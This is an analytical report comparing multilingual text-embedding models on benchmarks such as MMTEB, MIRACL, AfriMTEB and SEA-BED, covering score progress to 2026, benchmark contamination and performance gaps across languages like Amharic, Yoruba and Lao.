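In MMTEB, a classifier gets 8 to 16 labelled examples per category, typically in the language of the test, while a search engine gets none. For classification, the embedding model therefore only has to give texts from different categories vectors that differ in some consistent way, even if it does not understand the texts.

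Suppose an English model gives all Hindi messages almost the same vector, except that one of the several hundred numbers is 0.02 when the message contains the word for "train" and 0.01 when it does not. Cosine similarity treats all the numbers alike, so this difference would hardly affect a search. But a classifier can learn from labelled examples to give this number a large weight, and so separate travel messages from the rest.

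Such differences exist even in a language the model never learned. An English tokenizer may cut a Hindi word into single characters, but it cuts the word the same way each time. Very superficial clues also help with some of the Indic tasks. One task asks which of 22 languages a text is in, and for several of these the script alone nearly identifies the language. Another uses Urdu written in the Latin alphabet, which an English tokenizer can handle.

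The English model scored only 4.0 on clustering, which supports this explanation. Clustering can involve the same kinds of topics as classification, but it relies on the distances between vectors and has no labelled examples to correct them.

Part of the contrast between classification and search comes from the scoring. With two equally common categories, guessing gets 50% right, so a classification score of 45.2 may reflect little real ability. In search, guessing scores close to zero. If one document out of 1,000 is relevant, a random ordering has an expected nDCG@10 of about 0.5 out of 100. Chance scores are higher when there are fewer candidates, as in the Indic benchmark's reranking task, where the model orders nine Wikipedia paragraphs for each query and one is relevant. The English model scored about 42 on this task, compared with 12.9 in search, but a random ordering would score about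 31. Multilingual-e5-large scored about 86.

Bitext mining is harder still for an English model because the two sentences may share neither words nor script. In Flores, a widely used set of translated sentences, the model has to find the right English sentence among 1,012. In a search within one language, a name or number that appears in both the question and the passage can bring their vectors closer, which may explain why the English model did slightly better on search. The search score comes from only two tests, both reusing short reading-comprehension passages. Large collections of real documents would probably be harder for all these models.

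### Large models built on an English backbone

GritLM-7B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct are both built on Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained mostly on English text. Their main competitor was multilingual-e5-large-instruct, a version of multilingual E5 trained to follow instructions. It has only 560 million parameters, about a twelfth as many, but it is built on XLM-R, which was trained on text in about 100 languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues compared the three models on all their benchmarks. The table gives the average over all tasks.

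| Model | Broadest benchmark | Europe | Indic |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 63.2 | 62.2 | 70.2 |
| GritLM-7B | 60.9 | 63.0 | 60.2 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 60.3 | 61.7 | 60.0 |

GritLM narrowly led on the European benchmark, where e5-mistral came third. On the Indic benchmark, both scored about 10 points below the smaller model, and even multilingual-e5-small, with an average of 64.7, beat them. In individual languages, the Mistral-based models did well in widely spoken European ones, but their rank fell and became more erratic as the number of native speakers declined. On the broadest benchmark, the smaller model's advantage was largest in languages with fewer than 300 million speakers.

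GritLM's lead on the European benchmark may be partly due to English-only tests, which make up nine of the benchmark's 15 search tests.

The Mistral-based models were weaker at some tasks than others. GritLM had the best search score on the broadest benchmark, perhaps partly because it can read longer texts. It trailed multilingual-e5-large by only 3 points in Indic search, but by 19 in bitext mining. Mistral had evidently learned enough Hindi and Bengali to match a question with a passage in the same language, but it connected these languages only loosely with English and with each other.

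Enevoldsen and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining, since all three models were fine-tuned on similarly multilingual data. That is plausible, but Multilingual E5 also trained on loosely matched pairs before fine-tuning, a stage that e5-mistral skipped, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The smaller model therefore had more exposure to these languages in two stages of its training. Instructions do not explain its advantage, because multilingual-e5-large, which does not use them, also beat both larger models on the Indic benchmark, with a score of 66.4.

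Earlier results from a different backbone also suggest that pretraining matters. In 2022, Muennighoff and colleagues tested an embedding model based on the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a language model whose developers had chosen which languages to include. The embedding model did very well in Hindi, Portuguese, Chinese and French, which BLOOM had been trained on extensively, but poorly at matching sentences in German, which was not among the chosen languages. It was also competitive in Russian and Japanese, which had entered the pretraining data by accident. German is closely related to English and has far more digital text than Hindi, so its low score is hard to explain except by the lack of German pretraining data.

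In these tests, several billion extra parameters did not make up for having little or no training data in a language. Large models pretrained on many languages have since outperformed multilingual E5, so size is not a handicap in itself.

### Commercial services in 2023

Companies that bought embeddings from an online service had few options in early 2023. In January and February 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues tested services from OpenAI, Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha. On BEIR's English tests, they used OpenAI's and Cohere's models to reorder the 100 passages that BM25 had ranked highest. OpenAI's model did best, with an average nDCG@10 of 50.0, against 47.6 for Cohere's larger English model and 42.4 for BM25 alone. But OpenAI did not recommend its model for other languages, so Kamalloo and colleagues left it out of their multilingual test. OpenAI's later models do support other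 languages.

Cohere sold a separate multilingual model trained on 1.4 billion question-answer pairs from the web in more than 100 languages. Kamalloo and colleagues used it to search the full MIRACL collections in 17 languages. They compared it with BM25 and with mDPR, an older open model trained to identify relevant text using English data. They also tested a hybrid that puts the Cohere similarity score and the BM25 score on the same scale and adds them. The table gives nDCG@10 multiplied by 100, with the languages grouped by the size of their Wikipedia.

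| Language | BM25 | mDPR | Cohere | Cohere + BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Under 200,000 articles* | | | | |
| Bengali | 50.8 | 44.3 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Hindi | 45.8 | 38.3 | 49.3 | 62.3 |
| Swahili | 38.3 | 29.9 | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| Telugu | 49.4 | 35.6 | 61.3 | 68.6 |
| Thai | 48.4 | 35.8 | 54.6 | 67.8 |
| Yoruba | 1.9 | 39.6 | 76.2 | 73.5 |
| *200,000 to 600,000* | | | | |
| Finnish | 55.1 | 47.2 | 63.4 | 71.6 |
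| Indonesian | 44.9 | 27.2 | 44.6 | 56.5 |
| Korean | 41.9 | 41.9 | 49.6 | 59.7 |
| *Over 600,000* | | | | |
| Arabic | 48.1 | 49.9 | 61.7 | 68.6 |
| Chinese | 18.0 | 51.2 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| French | 18.3 | 43.5 | 46.2 | 43.4 |
| German | 22.6 | 49.0 | 43.6 | 46.8 |
| Japanese | 36.9 | 43.9 | 46.0 | 55.7 |
| Persian | 33.3 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 52.0 |
| Russian | 33.4 | 40.7 | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| Spanish | 31.9 | 47.8 | 23.3 | 34.9 |
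| **Average** | **36.4** | **42.0** | **51.2** | **57.9** |

Cohere's model beat keyword search (BM25) in 15 of the 17 languages, practically tied with it in Indonesian and clearly lost in Spanish. Its average lead of 14.8 points somewhat overstates its advantage. BM25 scored only 1.9 in Yoruba, so far below its other results that the score probably reflects a fault in the set-up rather than the difficulty of the language. Without Yoruba, the lead is 11.1 points.

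mDPR, which learned relevance only from English, did well mainly in languages with a large Wikipedia. It beat BM25, a keyword search method, in all eight of those languages. In the nine others, it won only in Yoruba, where BM25's score is suspect, tied in Korean, and lost in seven, including Hindi and Thai. Its backbone, multilingual BERT, had learned only from Wikipedia and so had seen much less text in languages such as Telugu and Swahili.

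Adding BM25 keyword search to Cohere's model improved results in 14 languages, often by 8 points or more. The cheaper combination of BM25 and mDPR averaged 56.7, close to the 57.9 for BM25 and Cohere, and did better in several languages with a large Wikipedia, including Spanish, German and Chinese. So in 2023, keyword search still found many relevant passages that embeddings missed.

Cohere's model scored poorly in Spanish mainly because it had to search the whole collection. When it only had to reorder BM25's top 100 passages, its score rose from 23.3 to 50.7. Aleph Alpha's model was tested only on reordering, and only in German, Spanish and French, where it scored 39.6, 48.2 and 41.5. It beat BM25 but trailed Cohere's model in all three languages, although it had 13 billion parameters and its maker offered it specifically for these languages.

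## How much have multilingual models improved, and what do the scores show?

When Enevoldsen and colleagues published MMTEB in February 2025, the best publicly available model they tested averaged 63.2 on its broadest benchmark. In spring 2026 the leading model averaged 74.3. Search and classification improved a lot, and separate tests confirm this for languages such as Chinese, Persian and Russian. There is much less evidence of improvement for languages with little text online, because their scores hardly affect the average.

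### Scores from 2022 to 2026

In the table, MIRACL tests search within single languages, while the MMTEB column gives the average over all tasks in the broadest benchmark, which include search, classification, bitext mining and several other types. A one-point difference therefore doesn't mean the same thing in both columns. MMTEB appeared only in 2025, so older models were scored on it after their release.

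| Released | Model | MIRACL | MMTEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 31.4 | – |
| January 2024 | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 44.0 | – |
| January 2024 | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 54.9 | 58.9 |
| February 2024 | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | – | 63.2 |
| March 2025 | Gemini Embedding | – | 68.3 |
| June 2025 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | – | 70.6 |
| September 2025 | EmbeddingGemma | – | 61.2 |
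| October 2025 | llama-embed-nemotron-8b | – | 69.5 |
| By March 2026 | Best model before Harrier | – | 72.3 |
| Spring 2026 | Gemini Embedding 2 | – | 69.9 |
| Spring 2026 | Harrier, 270 million parameters | – | 66.5 |
| Spring 2026 | Harrier, 600 million parameters | – | 69.0 |
| Spring 2026 | Harrier, 27 billion parameters | – | 74.3 |
| October 2026 | EmbeddingGemma 2 | – | 61.4 |

The MIRACL figures come from OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), and most of the MMTEB figures come from Microsoft. OpenAI's first MIRACL score, for ada-002, was very low. BM25, a free keyword formula, averaged 36.4 in the comparison by Kamalloo and colleagues. If the two averages cover roughly the same languages, customers who searched in those languages with ada-002 would on average have got better results from BM25. Thirteen months later, ada-002's larger successor scored 23.5 points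 higher.

On MTEB's English tasks, the same change of model raised the average by only 3.6 points, from 61.0 to 64.6. The two increases are not strictly comparable, because the English average includes classification and other tasks on which models tend to differ less than in search. Still, OpenAI seems to have made most of its progress in languages its earlier model handled badly.

OpenAI has not replaced the larger model since. In August 2026, the product page for *text-embedding-3-large* still described it as the company's most capable embedding model for English and other languages. It scores 7.6 points lower on MMTEB than the smallest Harrier, which is free to download, so products that still use it have missed two years of improvements in other models.

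Some of the improvement since 2024 comes from larger models. The largest Harrier has about 48 times as many parameters as multilingual-e5-large-instruct. The 600-million-parameter Harrier is almost the same size as that older model and scored 5.8 points higher, so about half of the 11-point increase remains when size is roughly constant. Small models have improved too. The smallest Harrier, with 270 million parameters, beats GritLM-7B, which has about 26 times as many and averaged 60.9.

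### The newest models

Harrier led the MMTEB leaderboard on 6 April 2026. Several companies have released multilingual models since then, but their headline results mostly come from other tests, so it is hard to tell whether any would beat Harrier's MMTEB average.

NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron 3 Embed in July, in versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and published results only for search. The larger version averaged 75.5 (nDCG@10) on MMTEB's search tasks. It also led RTEB (the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark), a newer collection of search tests that keeps some datasets secret so that developers cannot train on them. However, NVIDIA's published RTEB average of 78.5 covers only 16 public tasks. The smaller version scored 71.0 on MMTEB's search tasks, compared with 59.7 for an earlier NVIDIA model of about the same size.

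The successor, Nemotron 3.5 Embed, followed in December. Oldridge (2026) reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* that the model family led RTEB on 30 November. The new models also accept images of documents, but they keep the text embeddings of Nemotron 3, so users don't have to recompute their stored vectors. The July results should therefore still apply to plain-text searches.

Cohere's September 2026 announcement, *Embed 5*, introduces two commercial models for more than 100 languages. The more expensive one, Pro, had the highest average score of all the models Cohere tested and did particularly well on financial data, PDFs and documents with many visual elements. These results are more about business documents than about languages, and the average can't be compared with an MMTEB score because Cohere chose the tests.

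Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 is much smaller and can run on a phone. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 744 million parameters that accepts text, images, video and sound. It needs only 271 million of them for text alone, compared with 308 million in the first EmbeddingGemma. A compressed version stores most of the weights in 4 bits each. On a Pixel 11 Pro, its text part uses at most 191 megabytes of memory, and the full model 567 megabytes.

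On multilingual text, EmbeddingGemma 2 does about as well as its predecessor, averaging 61.4 over all tasks against 61.2. When each type of task counts equally, it is slightly worse, at 53.8 against 54.3, and its English score fell from 69.7 to 68.5. Schechter Vera and colleagues call the rise in the overall average an improvement and credit bitext mining and classification, which implies that the model got worse at some other types of task. The product documentation, Google's *EmbeddingGemma*, cites only a computer code benchmark as evidence of better quality, and the gain there is large, from 68.8 to 78.7. Google's team has added images and sound and reduced the number of text parameters without much loss in multilingual text. This is useful, but it does not mean that the model handles more languages well.

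### Which abilities improved

Zhang and colleagues, who built Qwen3 Embedding, broke down the MMTEB average by task type for their own model and several others. Comparing three of these models shows where the gains up to mid-2025 came from.

| Model | Search | Classification | Bitext mining | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 59.3 | 60.3 | 62.2 | 58.9 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 57.1 | 64.9 | 80.1 | 63.2 |
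| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.9 | 74.0 | 80.9 | 70.6 |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores 13.8 points higher than multilingual-e5-large-instruct on search, 9.1 higher on classification and only 0.8 higher on bitext mining. Each type's effect on the overall average also depends on its number of tasks. Of the benchmark's 131 tasks, 43 are classification, 18 are search and 13 are bitext mining. Classification therefore contributed 9.1 × 43/131, or about 3.0 points, of the 7.4-point overall increase. Search contributed 1.9 points and bitext mining less than 0.1. The rest came from clustering, similarity and a few smaller types.

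Search has continued to improve, since NVIDIA's 75.5 from July 2026 is another 4.6 points above Qwen3's score.

The lack of progress in bitext mining matters because most of the languages in MMTEB appear only in this type of task. Multilingual E5 was already strong at it, probably because its training pairs included many translations. Qwen3-Embedding-8B has about 13 times as many parameters and was trained on far more text, yet it is hardly any better at matching translations, possibly because the remaining errors are concentrated in languages that neither model learned in pretraining. If so, larger models trained on the same languages would not correct those errors.

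Cross-lingual search has probably improved even more than search within one language. On XTREME-UP, the test with questions in underserved languages, Gemini Embedding scored an MRR@10 of 64.3, while Lee and colleagues reported 35.0 for an earlier multilingual model from Google and 18.8 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. If the first relevant passage always appeared at the same rank, a score of 64.3 would put it between first and second place, and 18.8 between fifth and sixth.

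Search has also improved in languages with more resources. On the news articles in NeuCLIRBench, Lawrie and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B scored 92% higher than e5 Large with English queries and 67% higher with queries in the language of the articles. Neither XTREME-UP nor NeuCLIRBench is part of the MMTEB average, so these gains are good evidence that models have improved beyond the leaderboard's own tests.

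Compressing a model to fit on a phone may undo some of this progress. On an audio benchmark's search tests, EmbeddingGemma 2 scored 71.6 within a language and 67.7 across languages. The most heavily compressed version scored 67.9 and 60.3, so it lost about twice as much across languages as within one. Schechter Vera and colleagues tested the full and compressed models with different software, which may account for part of the loss but less obviously explains why the loss was larger across languages.

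### Does English pay for the other languages?

Yu and colleagues' multilingual Arctic-Embed 2.0 models search in English about as well as the company's earlier English-only models. Adding languages could have made them worse at English, because a model has a limited number of parameters. On BEIR's English search tests, the large model scored 55.6, compared with 56.0 for its English-only predecessor, and the medium-sized model scored 55.4, compared with 54.9 for its predecessor. On four European languages from MIRACL, including English, the large model scored about 20 points higher than its predecessor.

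Among IBM's Granite R2 models, by contrast, the English model does better on English search. It scores 56.4 and the larger of the two multilingual models scores 52.6, even though the multilingual model has 311 million parameters and the English one has 149 million. Nearly all of the extra parameters are probably token vectors, because a multilingual tokenizer has a much longer list of tokens and the model stores a vector for each. If so, the two models have about the same capacity for processing text.

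The two cases differ mainly in how many languages the developers tried to serve. Yu and colleagues concentrated on European languages, and the decline in Chinese, Japanese and Korean during training suggests that some of the resulting loss was in languages they had not prioritised. IBM's team made search data for 52 languages. A small model may be able to add a few related languages with almost no loss in English, but lose some English performance when it covers many different ones. However, the teams also used different training data and methods, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation.

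Large multilingual models show little sign of sacrificing English performance to cover more languages. Zhang and colleagues reported that Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 75.2 on the newer English version of MTEB, while NV-Embed-v2, an English-focused NVIDIA model with a similar number of parameters, scored 69.8. On the multilingual benchmark, the scores were 70.6 and 56.3. Qwen3 is newer and has a better backbone, so it might have scored even higher in English if Alibaba had trained it on English alone.

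EmbeddingGemma 2's new abilities in code, images and sound are a more likely cause of the drop in its English score than gains in other languages. Its multilingual average did not rise enough to suggest that other languages improved at the expense of English.

### Rankings and training on the test

The MMTEB leaderboard ranks models by a Borda count rather than by their average score. *Llama‑Embed‑Nemotron‑8B Text Embedding Model Ranks First on Multilingual MTEB Leaderboard*, a 2025 post about NVIDIA's model, explains that a model receives more votes from each task the higher it places on that task. A model that is slightly better than its rivals on many tasks can therefore outrank one that is much better on a few.

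A model can have a higher average score than another and still rank below it. NVIDIA's model ranked first in October 2025 with an average of 69.5, although Qwen3-Embedding-8B averaged 70.6. The 600-million-parameter version of Harrier has a slightly higher average than Gemini Embedding but ranked five places lower in April 2026.

A Borda count can also reverse the order of two models when neither has changed. In October 2025, Gemini Embedding was second, ahead of Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In spring 2026, the top-ten list in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* had Qwen3 fourth and Gemini fifth. New competitors are a likely reason, because a new model that beats Gemini but not Qwen3 on a task shifts the gap in votes in Qwen3's favour.

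Rankings of embedding models also shift with the choice of datasets, according to research from May 2026. A difference of a few places is therefore a weak reason to choose one model over another. The progress since 2024 is visible by any of these measures, with later models scoring higher, often by a wide margin.

Training on the benchmark's own tasks is a more serious problem for comparisons between the leading models. The leaderboard lists a "zero-shot" percentage for each model, the share of tasks whose datasets do not appear in the training data its developers declared. According to The Decoder, the figure was 78% for Harrier and 73% for KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which ranked second. Llama-embed-nemotron-8b, Gemini Embedding and the Qwen3 models all had 99%.

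The two highest-ranked models had trained on data from about 29 and 35 of the 131 tasks, and the next five on data from about one each. This is not necessarily cheating, because many datasets include a portion intended for training, and a developer may have used only that. But even then, the model has learned the test's style, topics and labelling habits, an advantage it would not have in ordinary use.

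Harrier's average is 3.7 points higher than Qwen3-Embedding-8B's. For training on 22% of the tasks to explain the whole difference, it would have to add about 17 points to the score on each of them. A gain that large is possible, since Lee and colleagues got about as much on classification from synthetic examples that resembled the tests. Much of Harrier's lead over the models with 99% might therefore come from training on the test tasks.

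The same explanation can't account for the overall progress. Harrier scores 11 points higher than multilingual-e5-large-instruct, and the familiar tasks would each have to gain about 50 points to produce that difference. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has almost no declared overlap, still beats multilingual-e5-large-instruct by 7.4 points. That figure is probably a better estimate of progress up to mid-2025 than any comparison involving Harrier.

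The percentages are imperfect because they rely on what developers declare and count only named datasets. If a developer has a language model write thousands of examples in the style of a test, a model trained on them may still count as zero-shot. Schechter Vera and colleagues excluded from their comparisons any model that had trained on more than 25% of the test data. This rule would exclude KaLM but not Harrier, although the two differ by only five percentage points.

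The same question applies to NVIDIA's search results. NVIDIA lists MIRACL, MLQA, SpartQA, Winogrande, TempReason and a set of Stack Overflow questions among the public datasets used to train Nemotron 3 Embed. Six of the 18 search tasks in the MMTEB average are based on these datasets. If training on them raised the score on each of the six tasks by about 14 points, that would explain the model's entire lead over Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The 11-point gain over NVIDIA's earlier small model is harder to explain this way, because it would require an extra 34 points on each of the six. NVIDIA's results on RTEB's secret datasets would be better evidence than either average.

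Another way to look for such familiarity is to reword the test, as the benchmark HTEB does. Models score lower on the reworded items. A model that had learned the original wording would show this drop, but so would one that is sensitive to phrasing. In both cases, the published scores overstate how well the model handles the many ways people phrase a question. A careless rewording could also lower scores by making a question harder or changing its answer.

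This weakens the evidence of progress only if newer models, which have had more opportunity to train on the tests, lose more points than older ones. If both lose about the same number, the improvement is as large as it seemed.

### English in a multilingual average

A more basic objection is that the multilingual average largely tests English. Of the 18 search tasks, 11 are in English only. They include legal statutes, scientific papers and three sets of reasoning puzzles, which the benchmark's developers turned into search tasks by asking models to find the right answer in a list. Of the other seven, one is in Danish, one is in Chinese, one is in English and French, and four cover all the remaining languages.

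This may explain why, in the table of abilities, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 2 points higher than multilingual-e5-large-instruct in search but 18 points lower in bitext mining, where no model can succeed through English alone. Its good search score may come more from its strong English than from its handling of other languages.

The weights also differ greatly between languages. MIRACL counts as one task out of 131, and Swahili is one of its 18 languages. If a new model raised the Swahili score on MIRACL by 30 points, which would greatly improve search for Swahili speakers, the overall average would rise by 30/(18 × 131), or about 0.01 points. The same improvement on ArguAna, an English test of finding counterarguments, would raise the average by 0.23 points.

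Even tasks that cover many languages contain a lot of text translated from English. Belebele, the search task with the widest coverage, uses short passages and questions that people translated from English into more than 100 languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues excluded machine-translated datasets from their benchmarks but allowed human-translated ones like this. An advantage of such datasets is that every language gets the same questions, so scores are comparable across languages.

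But a Swahili speaker is more likely to ask about a Kenyan school exam or a local crop disease than about the subjects of English travel guides and news stories, and translated sentences often keep some of the original's structure. The topics and the sentence structure both probably make the test easier than real Swahili searches for a model that learned mostly from English. Older models had the same advantage, so translation inflates the scores more clearly than it inflates the improvement. MIRACL avoids this problem because native speakers wrote its questions, but it covers far fewer languages.

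The uneven weighting weakens the claim of progress more than the other objections do, at least for smaller languages. If a model gained 20 points on the 11 English search tasks and nothing on the other seven, its search average would rise by 12 points, almost as much as the actual gain between multilingual-e5-large-instruct and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The results on XTREME-UP and NeuCLIRBench rule out a case this extreme, but they do not cover most of the world's languages. Search in Yoruba, for example, could have failed to improve since 2024 without any visible effect on the MMTEB average.

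## How large are the gaps between languages now?

The best multilingual models now perform almost equally well across the large European languages. In many African and South-East Asian languages, they do much worse, or one model does well where another nearly fails. In a May 2026 study of Amharic, which has more than 58 million speakers, plain keyword search beat four of five recent multilingual models.

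### Which scores can be compared

*Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages* (Dadas, Poświata and colleagues, 2026) reports that BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2, a model with 9 billion parameters, averages 74.5 (nDCG@10) on Italian search tests and 60.4 on English ones. The model is unlikely to be better at Italian than at English. As with MIRACL, the tests differ between languages, and the Italian average covers 7 tests while the English one covers 22.

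One way around this problem is to use parallel texts, such as Belebele for search and Flores for bitext mining. For classification, SIB-200 tests whether systems can identify the topic of the same short texts in more than 200 languages and dialects. Another way is to compare several systems on the same test in one language, for example a multilingual model, BM25 and a model built for that language alone.

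Parallel texts remove differences in subject matter, but a test can still be harder in one language than in another. For *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote claims based on English health articles from the World Health Organization, and translators put the claims into ten African languages. Given a claim and a translated article, a system must find the sentences that support or refute the claim. The best embedding model scored 0.79 in English (nDCG@3), while the highest average across the African languages was 0.41. BM25, which is not trained on any language, fell about as far, from 0.78 to 0.38.

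Much of the drop therefore probably comes from the test. Annotators who write a claim while looking at the English article tend to reuse its words, while two translators may choose different words for the same thing. Words in some of these languages also change form more than they do in English, which hurts BM25 in particular, so the comparison is not exact. But without BM25's scores, the whole drop would have seemed to come from the embedding models.

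Tests that native speakers write from scratch are more realistic, but they take a lot of work. MIRACL took five person-years of annotation, according to Zhang's *Research Statement*. Most smaller languages have only translated tests or tests assembled from existing text, such as headlines and articles.

### Search in Amharic

In *The Multilingual Curse at the Retrieval Layer*, Alemneh, Mekonnen and de Rijke (2026) built such a test for Amharic, a Semitic language of Ethiopia with its own script. They collected 68,000 query-passage pairs from news sites, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer dataset. For news, the headline is the query and the article is the passage to find. They used 90% of the pairs for training and the rest, about 6,800, for testing.

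The researchers ran BM25 and five multilingual models as released, then fine-tuned two of the five on the training pairs. They also used those pairs to train their own search models, starting from language models trained only on Amharic. The last column of the table shows how many queries out of 100 failed to return the labelled passage in the first ten results.

| System | Parameters (millions) | MRR@10 | Missing, per 100 queries |
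|---|---|---|---|
| *Multilingual, as released* | | | |
| EmbeddingGemma | 300 | 0.448 | 38 |
| gte-multilingual-base | 305 | 0.557 | 25 |
| Harrier, smallest version | 270 | 0.576 | 25 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 560 | 0.603 | 21 |
| Arctic-Embed 2.0, large | 568 | 0.653 | 15 |
| *Keyword search* | | | |
| BM25 | – | 0.612 | 21 |
| *Multilingual, fine-tuned on Amharic* | | | |
| EmbeddingGemma | 300 | 0.718 | 14 |
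| Harrier, smallest version | 270 | 0.760 | 10 |
| *Amharic only* | | | |
| One vector per text | 110 | 0.774 | 9 |
| Late interaction | 110 | 0.803 | 7 |

Arctic-Embed was the only multilingual model that beat BM25 without fine-tuning, and its lead was small. The best Amharic model did far better than Arctic-Embed with about a fifth as many parameters.

Alemneh and colleagues write that the best multilingual model, Arctic-Embed, underperforms the best Amharic one by 23%. Arctic-Embed scores 0.653 and the Amharic model 0.803, so the shortfall is about 19%, and 23% is the Amharic model's lead. Part of the shortfall comes from a difference in method. The top Amharic model uses late interaction, which keeps one vector per token and compares them one by one, while the multilingual models compress each text into a single vector. Arctic-Embed falls about 16% short of the Amharic model that also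 uses a single vector.

Fine-tuning raised EmbeddingGemma's score by 60% and Harrier's by 32%. Harrier then scored only 0.014 below the single-vector Amharic model, so a multilingual model can evidently learn to search in Amharic. Fine-tuned Harrier also no longer needed an instruction before each query. The released version scored an nDCG@10 of 0.619 with the recommended instruction and 0.545 without it. Alemneh and colleagues did not fine-tune Arctic-Embed, which started from a higher score, so their results do not show whether a model trained only on Amharic would still beat the best multilingual one after the same fine-tuning.

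The highest score, 0.830, came from adding a reranker to the single-vector Amharic model. The reranker read the query together with each passage and reordered the first 50 results.

The gains from fine-tuning also make the original 19% harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on the training pairs raised Harrier's score by 0.184, more than the 0.150 gap between Arctic-Embed and the best Amharic model. The Amharic models had trained on about 61,000 pairs from the same sources as the test, while the released multilingual models had not. Some of the multilingual models' shortfall must come from weak Amharic, and some from a lack of training in matching these headlines with these kinds of articles. The study did not repeat the experiment with English headlines, which would show how much a model gains from such training in a language it already handles well.

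BM25 had no training on these pairs either, so this problem doesn't affect its lead over four multilingual models. However, a headline usually repeats words from its article, which helps keyword search, so BM25 would probably do less well on real questions that people type in their own words.

Each query also has only one passage labelled as relevant. If two newspapers report the same event and the search engine puts the unlabelled article first, the result counts as an error. The last column therefore overstates how often a user would find nothing useful, though this should affect the order of the systems less.

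The multilingual models in the study have at most 568 million parameters, and larger ones may well do better. On Belebele's Amharic passages, Gemini Embedding scores 10 points higher than multilingual-e5-large-instruct, which came second among the five models here.

### Nine African languages on the same texts

That Belebele result comes from AfriMTEB, a benchmark with 38 datasets in 59 African languages. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (Uemura, Zhang and Adelani, 2025) also introduces a smaller version in which almost every task covers the same nine languages. The table shows search scores (nDCG@10) from Belebele and classification scores from SIB-200, two parallel tests in the smaller version. "E5" is multilingual-e5-large-instruct.

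| Language | Search: Gemini | Search: E5 | Classification: Gemini | Classification: E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 92.7 | 87.0 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| Amharic | 91.1 | 81.1 | 71.7 | 72.9 |
| Zulu | 86.6 | 78.0 | 71.3 | 74.1 |
| Hausa | 86.5 | 77.5 | 69.7 | 71.3 |
| Xhosa | 86.3 | 77.6 | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| Kinyarwanda | 86.0 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| Igbo | 80.3 | 73.7 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| Yoruba | 75.0 | 63.0 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
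| Oromo | 68.2 | 66.3 | 57.2 | 57.1 |

Gemini's search score is 24 points lower in Oromo than in Swahili, although the questions and passages have the same content in both languages. Yoruba and Oromo have the lowest scores in both search and classification. Among the other seven languages, Gemini's search scores differ by up to 12 points, but its classification scores differ by only 4. This fits the earlier finding that a classifier can make up for poor embeddings by learning from labelled examples. A team that tests a model only on classification could wrongly conclude that it handles Igbo as well as Hausa.

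Belebele is better for comparing languages than for predicting how well a real search will work. Multilingual-e5-large-instruct scores 81.1 on Belebele's Amharic passages but 64.8 on the same measure in Alemneh and colleagues' test, which uses news and Wikipedia. Belebele's short passages on general subjects are probably easier to tell apart.

AfriMTEB also reverses a ranking from the multilingual leaderboard. On MMTEB, Qwen3-Embedding-8B beats multilingual-e5-large-instruct, an older and much smaller model, by 7.4 points. On the full AfriMTEB, Qwen3 loses by 10.8 points, averaging 50.5 against 61.3. The difference is largest in bitext mining, where Qwen3 scores 48.4 and E5 scores 85.8. In search, Qwen3 trails by about 4 points.

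Gemini Embedding has the best AfriMTEB search score, 77.5, but its overall average of 60.6 is also slightly below that of the older multilingual E5 model. AfriE5, a version of multilingual-e5-large-instruct that Uemura and colleagues adapted to the nine languages in the table, has the highest average, 62.4. Progress for African languages since 2024 therefore depends on the model and the task. Switching from multilingual E5 to Gemini would improve search, but choosing Qwen3 for its leaderboard rank would give worse results in most tasks.

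CIRAL, which pairs English queries with African-language passages, is closer to real use than Belebele. Its passages come from African news sites and blogs (*Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval*). But it has only 80 to 100 queries per language (*Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Reranking with Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, 2023), so a difference of a few points between two languages may be due to chance.

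Araújo and colleagues cite an experiment on CIRAL in which BM25 scored 5.8 points higher (nDCG@20) with queries translated by people than with those from Google Translate. That difference is far smaller than the loss in their own Tetun test.

### South-East Asia and India

The choice of model matters even more in South-East Asia. *SEA-BED* (Ponwitayarat, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 169 datasets, most written by native speakers, in ten languages. The number of datasets ranges from 70 for Indonesian to 4 for Tetun, so the scores can be used to compare models within a language but not to compare languages. The table shows the average scores of four models across all task types in six of the languages.

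| Language | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | GritLM-7B | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 78.3 |
| Thai | 81.1 | 81.5 | 72.8 | 55.2 |
| Tamil | 77.1 | 76.0 | 60.4 | 35.4 |
| Khmer | 78.1 | 75.5 | 52.6 | 30.2 |
| Burmese | 78.4 | 74.9 | 45.1 | 32.8 |
| Lao | 83.9 | 78.2 | 30.1 | 24.0 |

All four models score within about 2 points of each other in Indonesian, but the best and worst are 60 points apart in Lao. A company that tried OpenAI's smaller model on its Indonesian documents would have no reason to expect it to fail on Lao ones.

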